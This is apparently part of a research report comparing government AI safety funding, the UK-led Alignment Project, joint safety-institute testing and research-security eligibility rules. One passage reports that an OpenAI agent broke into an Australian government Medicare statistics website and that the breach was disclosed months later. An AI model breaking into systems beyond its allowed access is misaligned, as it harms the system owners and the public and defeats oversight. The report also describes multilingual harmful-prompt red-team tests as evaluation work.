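The government did not take up the proposal. AIIA's list of measures in the 12 May budget that affect technology companies includes some worth less than A$20 million, but no new money for the institute. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources mentioned the institute only as something it was still setting up. The institute's A$10.5 million for 2026–27 therefore appears to be unchanged.

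The budget also cut the department's uncommitted grant funding, which might have funded a grant programme, by A$166.2 million over five years, according to the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA, 2026). Industry put little pressure on the government to spend more on safety. AIIA mainly complained that the government had not invested enough in Australia's own AI capability.

### Mandatory tests on the same budget

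The institute's responsibilities grew before its budget did. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the company did not tell the government until September. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator that could fine developers of the most advanced models. Companies would have to manage serious risks and quickly report incidents, including AI behaviour that conflicts with the companies' intentions, according to the Associated Press's *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government* (2026).

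Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments of models, and that companies that refused to allow them could face penalties. This would solve the problem of access that worried Chaney, at least for companies that want to operate in Australia. It would also make testing errors more serious, because a flawed test for a regulator could lead to a wrongful fine or official approval of a dangerous model, whereas one by an advisory body leads to poor advice.

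The A$29.8 million was a budget for advice and monitoring. In 2027–28 the institute is due to get A$7.8 million, less than the year before. If the money is split equally, the testing team's share would pay for about eight specialists at the salary assumed above, and they would have to assess models from every major developer while also doing the institute's research. Unless the government adds money, assessments seem likely to take priority over research because only the assessments will have legal deadlines.

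The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government's plan provided for the people who would do the testing. The institute could hire some from abroad, but the British institute is looking for the same people with a far larger budget. The case for university grants is therefore stronger than it was a year earlier, because doctoral students who learn to evaluate models could later work for the institute or the regulator.

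### What membership of the network is worth

Australia's record suggests that a government's international commitments on AI safety are poor evidence that it funds research. Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and the Seoul Declaration in 2024, and was a founding member of the international network of safety institutes, all before it had its own institute. A few officials can attend the meetings and contribute to a joint test with help from researchers employed elsewhere.

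Kenya is also a founding member of the network, and Brazil, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates signed the Bletchley Declaration. None of these commitments came with a research budget, so a funding total would include these countries only where there is a budget line, a call for proposals or an award notice.

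## Money shared between governments

Governments can share the cost of AI safety research through a pooled fund, in which several funders support one call for proposals and one selection process. The UK-led Alignment Project, which Canada and Australia have both joined, comes closest to this. In co-funding, each funder pays its own researchers under a shared plan. South Korea and Australia promised money on roughly these terms in 2024 for research on AI-made content. Governments can also work together without sharing money, by contributing staff, translations and computer time, as the international network of AI safety institutes does when it tests models jointly.

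### How the Alignment Project chooses and pays

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with about £15 million. The project funds research on preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and on designing systems that don't attempt them, so nearly all of the fund fits the narrow count. By February 2026 new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and made 60 awards. The awards span eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

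The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a selection process run mostly by Britain. Applicants send a short outline through a British government website. Reviewers check whether it is relevant, feasible, original and useful in practice, and whether the team can deliver it. Each shortlisted applicant then works for about four weeks with a research sponsor, an expert who helps to improve the proposal. Sponsors don't sit on the panel that assesses the final version, since they might favour work they had helped to write. The other funders join at this stage, when each may score the applications by its own criteria.

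A grant winner's host institution signs an agreement with the funder or funders of the grant, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The funders pay the host directly, normally each month in arrears and only after it reports its progress. The host then pays any partners elsewhere. The institute recommends four to six months for projects it funds itself and up to two years for those funded by others. Only some of the funders accept applications from companies.

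Judging by these details, the funders appear to share a call for proposals and most of the reviewing, but each controls its own money. The Alignment Project therefore selects projects as a pooled fund, though its payments look more like co-funding.

### Canada's C$1 million

CIFAR intended Canada's contribution for Canadians from the start, although the technology news site BetaKit ran the headline *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, wrote that the Canadian AI Safety Institute would give up to C$1 million through CIFAR "specifically to support cutting-edge Canadian research". The four winners of February 2026, who received C$165,000 each for one year, work at the University of Toronto and the University of Alberta. Two of them are fellows at Amii, which names CIFAR's programme as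 the source of their funding (Amii, 2026). The money probably never left Canada.

The two Alberta projects study corrective training and rare failures. In Toronto, Zhijing Jin plans to use game theory to prove guarantees against misbehaviour when several AI agents work together without close supervision. Yonatan Kahn will generate artificial data from simulated particle physics. Because the team knows which quantities produced the data, it can check whether a model has learned them or has only picked up surface patterns. Kahn's project is basic research on how models learn, and it counts as alignment funding mainly because an alignment fund chose it.

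CIFAR probably made the final choice of which Canadian projects to fund, after British reviewers had narrowed the field. It can extend each grant for a second year, as Brooks reported. The first year costs C$660,000 of the C$1 million available, and extending all four grants would bring the total to C$1.32 million. The remaining C$340,000 is enough for only two extensions unless CIFAR adds money from the rest of its C$27 million.

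| Stage | Canadian money in the Alignment Project |
|---|---|
| Commitment, summer 2025 | Up to C$1 million |
| Awards, February 2026 | C$0.66 million |
| Spending by the end of November 2026 | About C$0.5 million |

The spending figure is an estimate, which assumes that all four projects started in March and received their money evenly.

Canada may have got more out of the fund than it put in. Its C$1 million is about 2 per cent of the £27 million, at C$1.85 to the pound, while Canadian teams lead at least five of the 60 or so projects, about 8 per cent. CIFAR pays for four of those projects, and Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero won a separate Alignment Project grant for its Scientist AI system. Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board. The UK institute says it takes conflicts of interest into account when it assigns reviewers.

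### Australia and the governments that stayed out

Australia's AI Safety Institute joined the fund in February 2026. The only governments among the funders are those of the UK, Canada and Australia, and the rest are companies, investors and philanthropies. The UK institute announced OpenAI's contribution but gave no figure for Australia's.

A cash contribution would be the first grant money from an institute that otherwise spends its budget in-house, and the zero recorded earlier for the institute would need correcting. The sum can't have been large at first, because the institute had only A$3.6 million for the financial year. Australia might also be contributing something other than cash, as Amazon Web Services does with computing credits.

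Japan, Singapore, South Korea, India and China have not joined the fund, although their researchers could apply. In February the UK government promised a second round for the summer, but the institute later closed applications and called a similar programme in 2026 "unlikely", according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. It still expects to offer other academic grants. If the fund doesn't reopen, Canada will need another use for the unawarded third of its C$1 million, most obviously the two extensions.

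### The 2024 pledges on synthetic content

Governments and foundations promised more than US$11 million for research on synthetic content (text, images, audio and video made by AI) when the international network of AI safety institutes first met, in San Francisco in November 2024. The amounts in the table come from NIST's fact sheet on the network's launch.

| Funder | Pledge | First year (US$ million) |
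|---|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | US$3.8 million for one fiscal year | 3.80 |
| Knight Foundation | US$3 million | 3.00 |
| South Korea, through its AI safety institute's programme | US$1.8 million a year for four years | 1.80 |
| Australia, through CSIRO | A$2.2 million a year | 1.42 |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI companies and philanthropies | US$1 million | 1.00 |
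| Omidyar Network | US$0.25 million | 0.25 |
| Total | | 11.27 |

The first-year amounts add up to US$11.27 million, so the announced total evidently includes only one year of the South Korean and Australian money. South Korea's pledge is the largest of the six, at US$7.2 million over four years. The American money also had to cover wider work on responsible AI in countries that receive US aid, so only part of it was for synthetic content.

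The announcement named no recipients, so the money is hard to trace. The American pledge of US$3.8 million is the most doubtful, because the Trump administration froze most foreign aid two months after the announcement and stopped running programmes through USAID in July 2025. Much of that money probably never reached researchers.

South Korea's pledge is worth about 2.5 billion won a year at 1,400 won to the dollar, or roughly an eighth of the science ministry's 2026 budget for AI safety and trust. That budget includes work on deepfakes, so the pledge is probably part of it rather than extra money. But the published figures don't list the deepfake projects separately, so they don't show whether the 2.5 billion won was spent.

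NIST described CSIRO as already "investing" its A$2.2 million a year, which suggests the money pays for research by CSIRO's own staff more than a new fund. Such research produces no award notices. The South Korean and Australian pledges, which total about US$3.2 million a year, are best counted as commitments.

Australia and Canada then led the writing of a fuller research agenda, which the network published for its meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It covers four areas:

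- safeguards that stop models from producing harmful content, such as sexual images of real people;
- tests of methods that show where content came from, such as watermarks;
- the effect of synthetic content on public trust;
- newer techniques, such as a text watermark that survives translation.

Most of this belongs in the broad count. One topic, whether further training strips a model of its safeguards, also fits the narrow count.

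Nine of the ten members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, all except the United States, support its *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content*. The agenda is not binding, and each member sets its own priorities. Canada made no pledge in 2024, but CIFAR has since funded a team working on forged court evidence and invited more proposals on synthetic content. Canada has thus funded research on the agenda's subject without any common fund.

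### Joint tests and contributions in kind

The network's members have published three rounds of joint tests.

| Date | Leaders | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | One of Meta's Llama models: general knowledge, made-up answers and ability in several languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, for the language tests | Safeguards in ten languages, and cybersecurity |
| July 2025 | Singapore and the UK | AI agents: data leaks and fraud in nine languages, and cybersecurity |

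Members can contribute work instead of money, as they did in the language tests of February 2025. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the institutes helped to translate more than 6,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers on subjects such as violent crime and privacy. Singapore ran the prompts through the models in all ten languages. Another language model judged the answers, and speakers of the languages also marked them so that the institutes could see where the automatic judge went wrong.

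If each prompt took five minutes, the translation would have taken about 500 hours, or three months of one person's work. That work would cost little, but a government can't easily buy it without finding speakers of each language who also understand the tests.

The July 2025 tests used the same approach for agents, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). Two models acted as agents and two others acted as judges. The automatic judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part in testing Telugu or Hindi because India isn't a member of the network.

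*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined what each member did in the three rounds. The institutes that led a round also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Australia ran its own tests in the last two rounds, and South Korea did so in the last one. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs. Canada translated, annotated and analysed Cantonese and Farsi. Kenya first annotated Kiswahili answers and later wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, which the leaders ran.

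Adan and colleagues argue that such arrangements can widen participation while leaving smaller partners dependent, and they call for every participant to have direct access to the models and lead at least one part. This criticism is less clear-cut for Canada, because a rich country with three national AI institutes could presumably have run models if it had wanted to. The records don't show whether it chose the smaller role. The criticism is more convincing for Kenya, which has a permanent team but no documented computing resources of its own.

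Two members can also cooperate directly. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the Singaporean and South Korean institutes tested whether agents leak sensitive data during 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee. Each institute contributed scenarios and scoring methods. In May 2026 Australia and the UK agreed to share information and do joint research, but the Australian government's *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security* mentions no funding.

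The cost of all this is already in the institutes' own budgets, so a funding total should add nothing for it.

### A new name and a narrower purpose

In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The United States had been the first chair. The founding priorities included AI safety research as well as testing. The UK government now describes the network's focus as the science of measuring and evaluating advanced AI, which suits joint tests and common standards better than a shared research fund.

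The network's main product since then has been a guide for independent evaluators, completed around its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guide covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and getting a model to show its full abilities, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Why governments might pool money and why they seldom do

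The economic argument for pooling is that safety findings benefit countries that didn't pay for them. Suppose a study costs 10 million and is worth 4 million to each of five countries. The total benefit is 20 million, but no country would fund the study alone, because it would pay 10 million to gain 4 million. If the five split the cost equally, each pays 2 million and has a net gain of 2 million. But each country would gain even more if the other four paid for the study without it.

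The Alignment Project fits this argument only partly. Its grants go to teams in Canada and at Yale, MIT and Stanford, which makes sense if a good result is useful wherever it comes from. But Canada reserved its money for Canadians. Five of the seven countries covered here contribute nothing, though their researchers will be able to read most of what the grantees publish. Members get a small advantage because the project receives a free licence to use whatever its grantees invent.

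Small funders also lack reviewers, and Canada's experience is strong evidence that sharing helps. For C$1 million, Canada got access to a competition with more than 800 applicants, expert help for its shortlisted teams and extra computing for the winners. CIFAR would have struggled to offer all of that alone, because few Canadian experts have no ties to the national AI institutes. Australia's institute, which was still hiring when it joined, had even more to gain. But this supports only a shared call, since Canada got these benefits while keeping control of its money.

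Accountability to taxpayers is probably the main reason governments don't pool their funding. A minister can easily defend giving C$660,000 to researchers in Toronto and Edmonton, but would find it harder to justify giving the same sum to a team at Stanford, even one with a better proposal. South Korea and Australia likewise channelled their 2024 pledges through national bodies. Canada and Germany's joint commitment to LawZero will send German money to an organisation based abroad, but LawZero's planned Berlin office and its Canadian data centre partners give both governments domestic benefits to cite.

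Differing priorities only partly explain why governments fund this research separately. CIFAR's co-directors wanted to start with known harms such as deepfakes, but CIFAR still joined an alignment fund that let each funder apply its own criteria. Nine members of the network agreed on what to study about synthetic content, but the governments that pledged money did so separately. Priorities do matter in the case of the United States, which didn't support that agenda. NIST has written about its work with the network in terms of American values and countering authoritarian influence, a purpose that other members might not want to fund.

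Secrecy hardly affects the grants, since the Alignment Project invites applications from any country, although funders may restrict publication in particular cases. It affects testing more. In July 2026 the Canadian institute advised evaluators to be open about methods but to withhold test data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. Governments can share such data with close partners, but probably not with a whole network. None of the three joint testing rounds covered chemical or biological weapons, and the first used a model whose weights anyone could download.

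## Who may receive the money

Canada reserved its share of the Alignment Project for Canadian teams, although the fund took applications from any country. Most of the governments covered here put similar limits on their own grants, through two sets of rules. Eligibility rules set who can apply and where the public money can go, and they mostly keep it at local institutions. Research security rules are meant to stop foreign states or militaries from gaining sensitive knowledge through research partnerships, and they can exclude someone who meets every eligibility rule.

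A programme can be open to a researcher who works abroad in four degrees:

- the researcher may lead the project;
- the researcher may join as a paid partner;
- the researcher may take part unpaid, for example as an adviser;
- the researcher may not take part.

### Nationality, residence and employer

"Foreign researcher" can mean a foreign citizen, someone who lives abroad or someone who works for a foreign institution, and funders often consider only one of these. Eligibility for a CIFAR Catalyst grant depends on the applicant's employer, so a Kenyan citizen who teaches at the University of Toronto can apply, but a Canadian citizen who teaches at the University of Nairobi can't.

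Citizenship matters more for government jobs. Australia's Public Service Act stops agencies from hiring non-citizens unless the agency head considers it appropriate, including for jobs at the Australian AI Safety Institute. Canada's research security rules depend on which institutions currently employ or fund a researcher rather than on citizenship.

### What the calls allow

Under CIFAR's October 2025 Catalyst call, lead researchers "must have a faculty affiliation at a Canadian university", but there is no citizenship requirement. Applicants can list collaborators, presumably including people abroad, but only the one or two lead researchers receive the grant. Eligible costs include professional services and travel, with no rule on where the people paid must live. A collaborator abroad could therefore perhaps be paid for a task such as translation, but could not hold part of the grant.

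CIFAR's 2026 call for Solution Networks was more open. According to Memorial University, each network needed two co-directors, up to four other members, and at least one person from a national AI institute. In the stream on synthetic content, "the majority of the team should be based in Canada". The stream on the Global South required only one member in Canada and one in the region where the team would apply its work. CIFAR preferred teams with members from two or more countries in that region. Neither stream required the co-directors to live in Canada.

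Network members can also receive stipends. Under CIFAR's general terms for Solution Networks, each co-director receives C$60,000 a year and each other core member C$25,000. In the 2026 call, CIFAR excluded members from government and industry from these stipends, but a lecturer in Nairobi could receive one.

The first two AI safety networks were less international than these rules permit. Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks* names four co-directors, all at universities in Ontario, including the directors of the project on Nigerian Pidgin. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada says the CIFAR stream is for "Canadian and international experts", which fits the networks much better than it fits the Catalyst grants.

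The other countries mostly require a local institution to hold the grant. Singapore's Digital Trust Centre paid only universities and public research institutes in Singapore, and the Chinese foundation's special calls on large models required a Chinese host institution. The foundation pays foreign scientists through a separate fund, but they have to come and work at a Chinese institution. Japan's Kakenhi grants are open to foreign citizens who belong to a Japanese research institution.

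| Programme | Researcher working abroad | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, led by the UK | May lead | Applicants could come from any country |
| Canada, Solution Networks on the Global South | May lead | No residence rule for co-directors |
| Canada, Solution Networks on synthetic content | May be a paid partner | Majority of the team in Canada |
| Canada, Catalyst grants | May take part unpaid | Leaders need a Canadian faculty post |
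| Singapore, Digital Trust Centre | May take part unpaid, at most | Money for institutions in Singapore |
| Japan, Kakenhi | May not lead | Leaders need a Japanese institution |
| China, foundation calls on large models | May not lead; partners unclear | Leaders need a Chinese host |
| India, safety projects | Unclear | All 13 projects have Indian hosts |
| Japan, AI Safety Institute contracts | Unclear | No published terms for foreign bidders |
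| South Korea, safety projects | Unclear | Safety budget not broken down by call |

Programmes with unclear eligibility rules are probably mostly closed to foreign applicants. All 13 Indian awards went to Indian organisations, although that could reflect who applied. In Japan and South Korea, officials set the topics, and a foreign team would struggle to win a contract with specifications in Japanese or Korean even if the rules allowed it to apply. Australia's institute is not in the table because it gives no grants.

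### Canada's list of sensitive research

Canada's main research security rule is Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern* (2023). Since May 2024 it has applied to university grants from the three federal research councils and the Canada Foundation for Innovation, another federal research funder. It works in five steps:

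1. The lead researcher checks whether the project aims to advance a technology on the government's sensitive list.
2. If so, everyone on the project compares their own ties with a second list, of research organisations that the government considers a security risk.
3. Anyone with a current tie to one of these organisations ends it or leaves the project.
4. Everyone with a named role in the application signs a form attesting that they have no such tie.
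5. After the award, the funder checks a random sample of grants. Public Safety Canada, the national security ministry, coordinates the checks on the signed forms.

The AI section of the Government of Canada's *Sensitive Technology Research Areas* covers AI chips, computer vision, data science, digital twins (virtual copies of physical objects), machine learning and natural language processing. Nearly all technical AI safety research involves machine learning or natural language processing, and the list has no exemption for safety research. A separate government list of sensitive technologies also includes generative AI, according to the University of Waterloo's *Sensitive Technology List (STL)*, but grant applicants don't have to use that list.

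The policy applies only to research that aims to advance a technology, not to research that just uses it. The Government of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* gives a social scientist who sorts data with AI as an example of use. The CIFAR project that surveys voters about chatbots would therefore probably fall outside the policy. Linglong Kong's research on corrective training would probably fall inside it, because better ways to train a model are an advance in machine learning.

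Evaluation is harder to classify. Testing a chatbot on existing questions uses AI, but inventing a better way to elicit a model's hidden abilities arguably advances it. The government advises researchers to be cautious when in doubt. If a grant pays for several projects and one of them advances a listed technology, the policy covers the whole grant.

### Which institutions, and what counts as a tie

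The January 2024 edition of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Named Research Organizations* lists 103 organizations, 85 of them in China, 12 in Iran and 6 in Russia. Many are military or police academies, but the list also includes large universities with strong computer science, such as Beihang, Harbin Institute of Technology and Tianjin. It does not include Tsinghua University, Peking University, Shanghai AI Laboratory or the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

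The Government of Canada calls the policy country-agnostic and describes excluding people by country of origin as "a discriminatory and unacceptable practice". The test itself is country-agnostic, since a Chinese citizen in Toronto with no tie to a listed body passes, while a Canadian citizen with a visiting post at Beihang fails. In practice, the burden falls mainly on researchers with Chinese connections because most of the listed bodies are in China.

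A researcher has a tie to an organisation if they work, hold an appointment or do research there. Receiving money or in-kind help from it, such as software or access to a laboratory, also counts. Past ties don't count, so someone who studied at Harbin and has left can join a project.

Publishing a paper with someone from a listed organisation doesn't create a tie to that organisation. But writing up the results counts as part of the funded work, so naming such a person as an author of a paper from the grant could breach the policy. The policy makes an exception for very large consortia whose author lists include people who took no part in the project.

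Students and postdoctoral researchers without a named role don't have to sign the form but must comply for as long as they work on the grant. If a check finds a false declaration, the funder can stop payments, demand money back or bar the researcher from future grants.

These checks are fairly light. The funders draw small samples twice a year, and Public Safety Canada sees only the form and the grant's title and abstract. An honest student will give up a scholarship or leave the project, but someone acting for a foreign military could lie on the form and would probably not be sampled.

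Canada's 2022 federal budget allocated C$125 million over five years to help universities with research security, according to Research Money's *Canada’s approach to protecting sensitive research lacks integration and scientific evidence*. That money covers every field of research, but it is two and a half times the original five-year budget of the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

### How the rules reach CIFAR

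The policy doesn't bind CIFAR directly because CIFAR is not a federal research council. The government applies research security requirements to outside funders through their contribution agreements. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Guidance for Research Organizations and Funders on Developing a Research Security Plan* (2024) requires these funders to submit a plan showing how they will avoid funding sensitive projects that involve people with ties to listed organisations.

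CIFAR receives its AI safety money under an agreement of this kind. CIFAR's *Research Security* mentions a plan and a security officer but doesn't set out the conditions, and the Catalyst call doesn't mention research security. CIFAR's conditions are presumably close to those of the research councils, but applicants have to ask CIFAR to confirm this.

The National Research Council's half of the programme works differently. The government's own scientists come under federal security policies, which include personnel checks.

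### The risk assessment for partnerships

Canada's second rule, the National Security Guidelines for Research Partnerships of July 2021, covers projects with private-sector partners. The guidelines are compulsory in selected federal programmes, according to the Government of Canada's *Annual Report on the Implementation of Research Security Policies*. Applicants fill in a form with one set of questions about the research and another about the partner.

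The first set concerns whether another state could use the results for military, intelligence or surveillance purposes. Research involving personal data or critical infrastructure also raises the risk. The second concerns whether a foreign government owns or influences the partner or could legally compel it to hand over what it learns, and whether the partner's staff have ties to foreign militaries.

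Under Canada's rules, a current tie to a listed organisation disqualifies a sensitive project, but applicants can propose ways to reduce a risk that comes from a partner. For example, a Toronto laboratory that wants to test models for a Chinese AI company could offer to keep unpublished attack methods from the company's staff, and officials would judge whether that was enough. Universities also have their own safeguards. *Leading Practices in Safeguarding Research* (2026), from U15 Canada, an association of research universities, covers network, device and campus security.

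### Security rules in Asia

Japan relies on export controls for most university research. The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires a licence to give controlled technology to a non-resident. Since May 2022 it has also covered residents under strong foreign influence, such as those who get at least a quarter of their income from a foreign government. As in Canada, the source of a person's money matters more than their nationality, but the Japanese rule covers specified technologies and has no general category for machine learning.

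Japan's AI Safety Institute will probably be stricter. In its April 2026 roadmap, the Cabinet Office planned to use the security clearance system to protect information in the institute's work on cybersecurity and national security. The 2024 law that created this system allows checks on a candidate's finances, criminal record and relatives' nationality, among other things. The ruling party's committee also wanted the institute to recruit experts from abroad. Those recruits could write benchmarks without clearance, but they might not get access to tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

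South Korea's National Research and Development Innovation Act lets ministries classify state-funded projects as security projects, which are subject to tighter controls. The intelligence service's planned research on AI and weapons of mass destruction is an obvious candidate for this classification. Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act requires a permit to send controlled technology abroad, including electronically. The requirement depends on the technology and its destination, and would not affect most published safety research.

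China also restricts how researchers share data. Under national rules from 2018, researchers who want to submit data from state-funded work to a foreign journal must first deposit it with their own institution. Rules from 2024 exempt academic cooperation from the official review of data leaving the country, unless the data include personal information or what the state considers "important data". A Chinese team could therefore share a general alignment method abroad quite easily, but might need approval to share records of real users' conversations with a chatbot. The foundation's late 2024 call required applicants to plan for open-source release, so foreigners may find it easier to get the results than to join a team.

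### One team in every programme

Suppose a lecturer at a university in Nairobi wants to lead a project on whether chatbots give dangerous help when people ask in Kiswahili. The team will first ask existing models translated questions about weapons, then develop a training method to fix the failures. The lecturer's partner is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who also belongs to the Vector Institute. The third member is a Kenyan citizen studying for a doctorate in Toronto, with a scholarship from a Chinese university.

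The lecturer can't lead a Catalyst project, and the partner can't lead this one either, because the October 2025 call required the main applicant to be an expert in the social sciences or humanities. The partner would need a colleague from a field such as law or political science to lead, and the lecturer would be a collaborator.

The Global South stream of the Solution Networks suits the team much better. The lecturer and the partner could be co-directors, which would also meet the requirements for members in Canada, in the Global South and at a national AI institute. A researcher from Tanzania, where people also speak Kiswahili, would strengthen the application. The team would have to promise a usable tool, and probably add some governance work, because CIFAR excluded purely technical solutions.

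Whether the student can stay on the project depends on which Chinese university pays the scholarship. If it is Tsinghua, the list does not bar the student. If it is Harbin Institute of Technology, the policy applies to the whole grant because the training method advances language technology. Assuming that CIFAR follows the federal rules, the student would then have to give up the scholarship or leave the project. The team could instead apply for two separate grants and keep the student on the testing, since the government judges each grant's eligibility separately.

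The Alignment Project would have let the lecturer lead, with the Kenyan university acting as host institution and passing money on to Toronto. Canada's contribution to the fund could have funded only a version led from Toronto.

In Singapore, someone at a local university or institute would have to lead the project. Either senior researcher might win a government visiting professorship, but that would pay more for a stay in Singapore than for the project. A Japanese university could propose the work through Kakenhi with the lecturer as a collaborator. If the student moved to Japan, the university would have to check whether the scholarship counted as foreign government money before sharing any controlled technology. In South Korea and India, the team would also need a local institution, and in India it would probably have to test Hindi or Tamil instead of Kiswahili.

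The student is the only team member with ties to China. The foundation's late 2024 call required the lead to have a senior title, so the student couldn't lead, but a professor at the university that pays the scholarship could. The scholarship could therefore be the team's only route to a Chinese grant, even though it could also exclude the student from a Canadian one.

The lecturer, whose idea it was, could have led in only two programmes, and by December 2026 neither was taking applications.

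### Whether the rules suit safety research

The case for limiting who may receive funding is fairly strong where safety researchers handle material they won't publish. For example, a set of prompts that reliably gets weapons instructions out of a chatbot is useful to an attacker. The Canadian government treats current ties to military universities as a risk mainly because someone whose salary or scholarship depends on one may be pressured to pass on what they know.

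The opposing argument is that safety findings do more good the further they spread, even to countries that didn't pay for them. The dispute over the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is partly about this. The US government put the academy on a trade blacklist in 2025, and the academy called the decision a "mistake" that would harm global cooperation, according to Chen's *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI*. The academy has an interest in saying so, but The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) also reported that the blacklisting would make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks.

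The United States now has much stricter rules than Canada. Since October 2026, the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic research, has barred senior researchers on its grants from working on the funded projects with organisations on US restricted lists. The journal *Science* reported that this would effectively end almost all collaboration with Chinese scientists on such grants, according to the University of Regina's *Research Security Weekly Update* (2026). Under the January 2024 list, a Canadian council grant could still fund joint work on AI risks with the Beijing academy.

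Canada's policy keeps people off a project but doesn't stop anyone from reading the results. When a team will publish its alignment research, the policy mainly protects the experience gained from doing the work, such as knowing which approaches failed. That experience has some value to a foreign military, but probably not much when the work is on making a model refuse requests in Kiswahili.

None of the rules described here separates safety work from capability work. Canada's distinction between using and advancing AI comes closest. Read literally, though, it would let a student with Harbin money work on the weapons questions, because putting questions to an existing chatbot only uses AI. It would bar the same student from working on the training method, which is safer to share.

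An exemption for safety research would be the simplest correction, but it would probably fail. Safety and capability research overlap too much, and applicants with Chinese co-authors would all describe their projects as safety research. Restricting access to the hazardous material would work better. The Canadian institute already recommends something like this for test data on weapons and cyberattacks. A similar rule for grants would keep the student away from the weapons questions but let them help with the training method.

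## How much money there is

Of the seven governments, Canada has announced the largest total for AI safety, C$250 million since 2024 (about US$180 million). China may spend more, but there is no reliable total for it. C$200 million of the Canadian money has no clear timetable, and if we count only budgets with a known period, Canada ranks fourth, behind Japan, South Korea and Singapore. India's five-year safety budget is smaller than the amount CIFAR alone had awarded by March 2026.

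### Putting the budgets in common units

Comparing the budgets takes four steps:

1. Divide a multi-year pledge by the number of years it covers.
2. Convert the result to US dollars.
3. Keep one-off money, such as a supplementary budget, apart from money that comes every year.
4. Estimate how much of the budget meets the narrow count and how much meets the broad count, which adds subjects such as bias and deepfakes.

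The conversions below use rates of 150 yen, 1,400 won, 7 yuan and 90 rupees to the US dollar, and value C$1 at US$0.72, S$1 at US$0.78 and A$1 at US$0.65. The yen rate is the one Japan's Cabinet Office used to compare the Japanese and American institutes, and the Singaporean rate comes from Nation Thailand's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026). The won rate is less certain, as MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025) used almost 1,480 to the dollar, a rate that would lower the South Korean figures by about 5 per cent.

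Market exchange rates also understate what money buys in India and China, where researchers cost less. This doesn't matter much, because India's safety budget would be below US$2 million a year even if it were quadrupled.

CIFAR's budget is a good example of the method. In the Canadian government's register of grants and contributions, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists an agreement to pay CIFAR C$27 million between 8 November 2024 and 31 March 2029. That is 1,604 days, or 4.39 years:

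$$\frac{\text{C\$}27\text{ million}}{4.39\text{ years}} = \text{C\$}6.15\text{ million a year} \approx \text{US\$}4.4\text{ million a year}$$

CIFAR's funding agreement pays out over several years, so the money counts as recurring until 2029. The broad count includes the full US$4.4 million a year. The narrow count is US$1.2 million a year, based on the roughly 27 per cent of CIFAR's awards up to March 2026 that went to alignment and control. Dividing the agreement's total by five, the number of years in the Canadian institute's overall budget, would give US$3.9 million a year, which is 12 per cent too low.

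### The seven countries side by side

A blank cell in the table means that the budgets, calls and notices behind it give no figure.

| Programme | Commitment | Period | US$ million a year | Known awards | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | 7.2 | C$4.1 million to 24 projects | High |
| Canada, expansion of the institute | C$50 million | | | | Amount firm, timing unknown |
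| Canada, LawZero | Up to C$150 million | | | | A ceiling |
| Singapore, Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million | Five years from October 2022 | 7.8 | 17 projects, at most S$26 million | High for the total, low for the safety share |
| Singapore, Robust AI | Up to S$12 million | Three years from July 2023 | 3.1 | 3 projects, at most S$12 million | A ceiling |
| Japan, AI Safety Institute | ¥8.8 billion | One-off, plan ends March 2027 | 59 (one-off) | | High, but includes robot safety |
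| Japan, National Institute of Informatics | ¥5.5 billion | Fiscal 2026, mostly one-off | 5 recurring, 31 one-off | | High for the total |
| South Korea, safety and trust | 27.4 billion won | 2027 | 19.6 | | Medium: a proposed amount |
| China, two foundation calls | 38 million yuan | 2024 to 2026 | 2.5 in 2025 and 2026 | | Low: a small part of the total |
| India, Safe and Trusted AI | ₹20.46 crore | Five years from March 2024 | 0.5 | 13 projects, amounts unpublished | High for the total |
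| Australia, AI Safety Institute | A$29.8 million | Four years from July 2025, then ongoing | 4.8 | No grants | High |

Canada has named LawZero as a recipient but has promised only a maximum amount, so the table lists the money as a commitment rather than an award.

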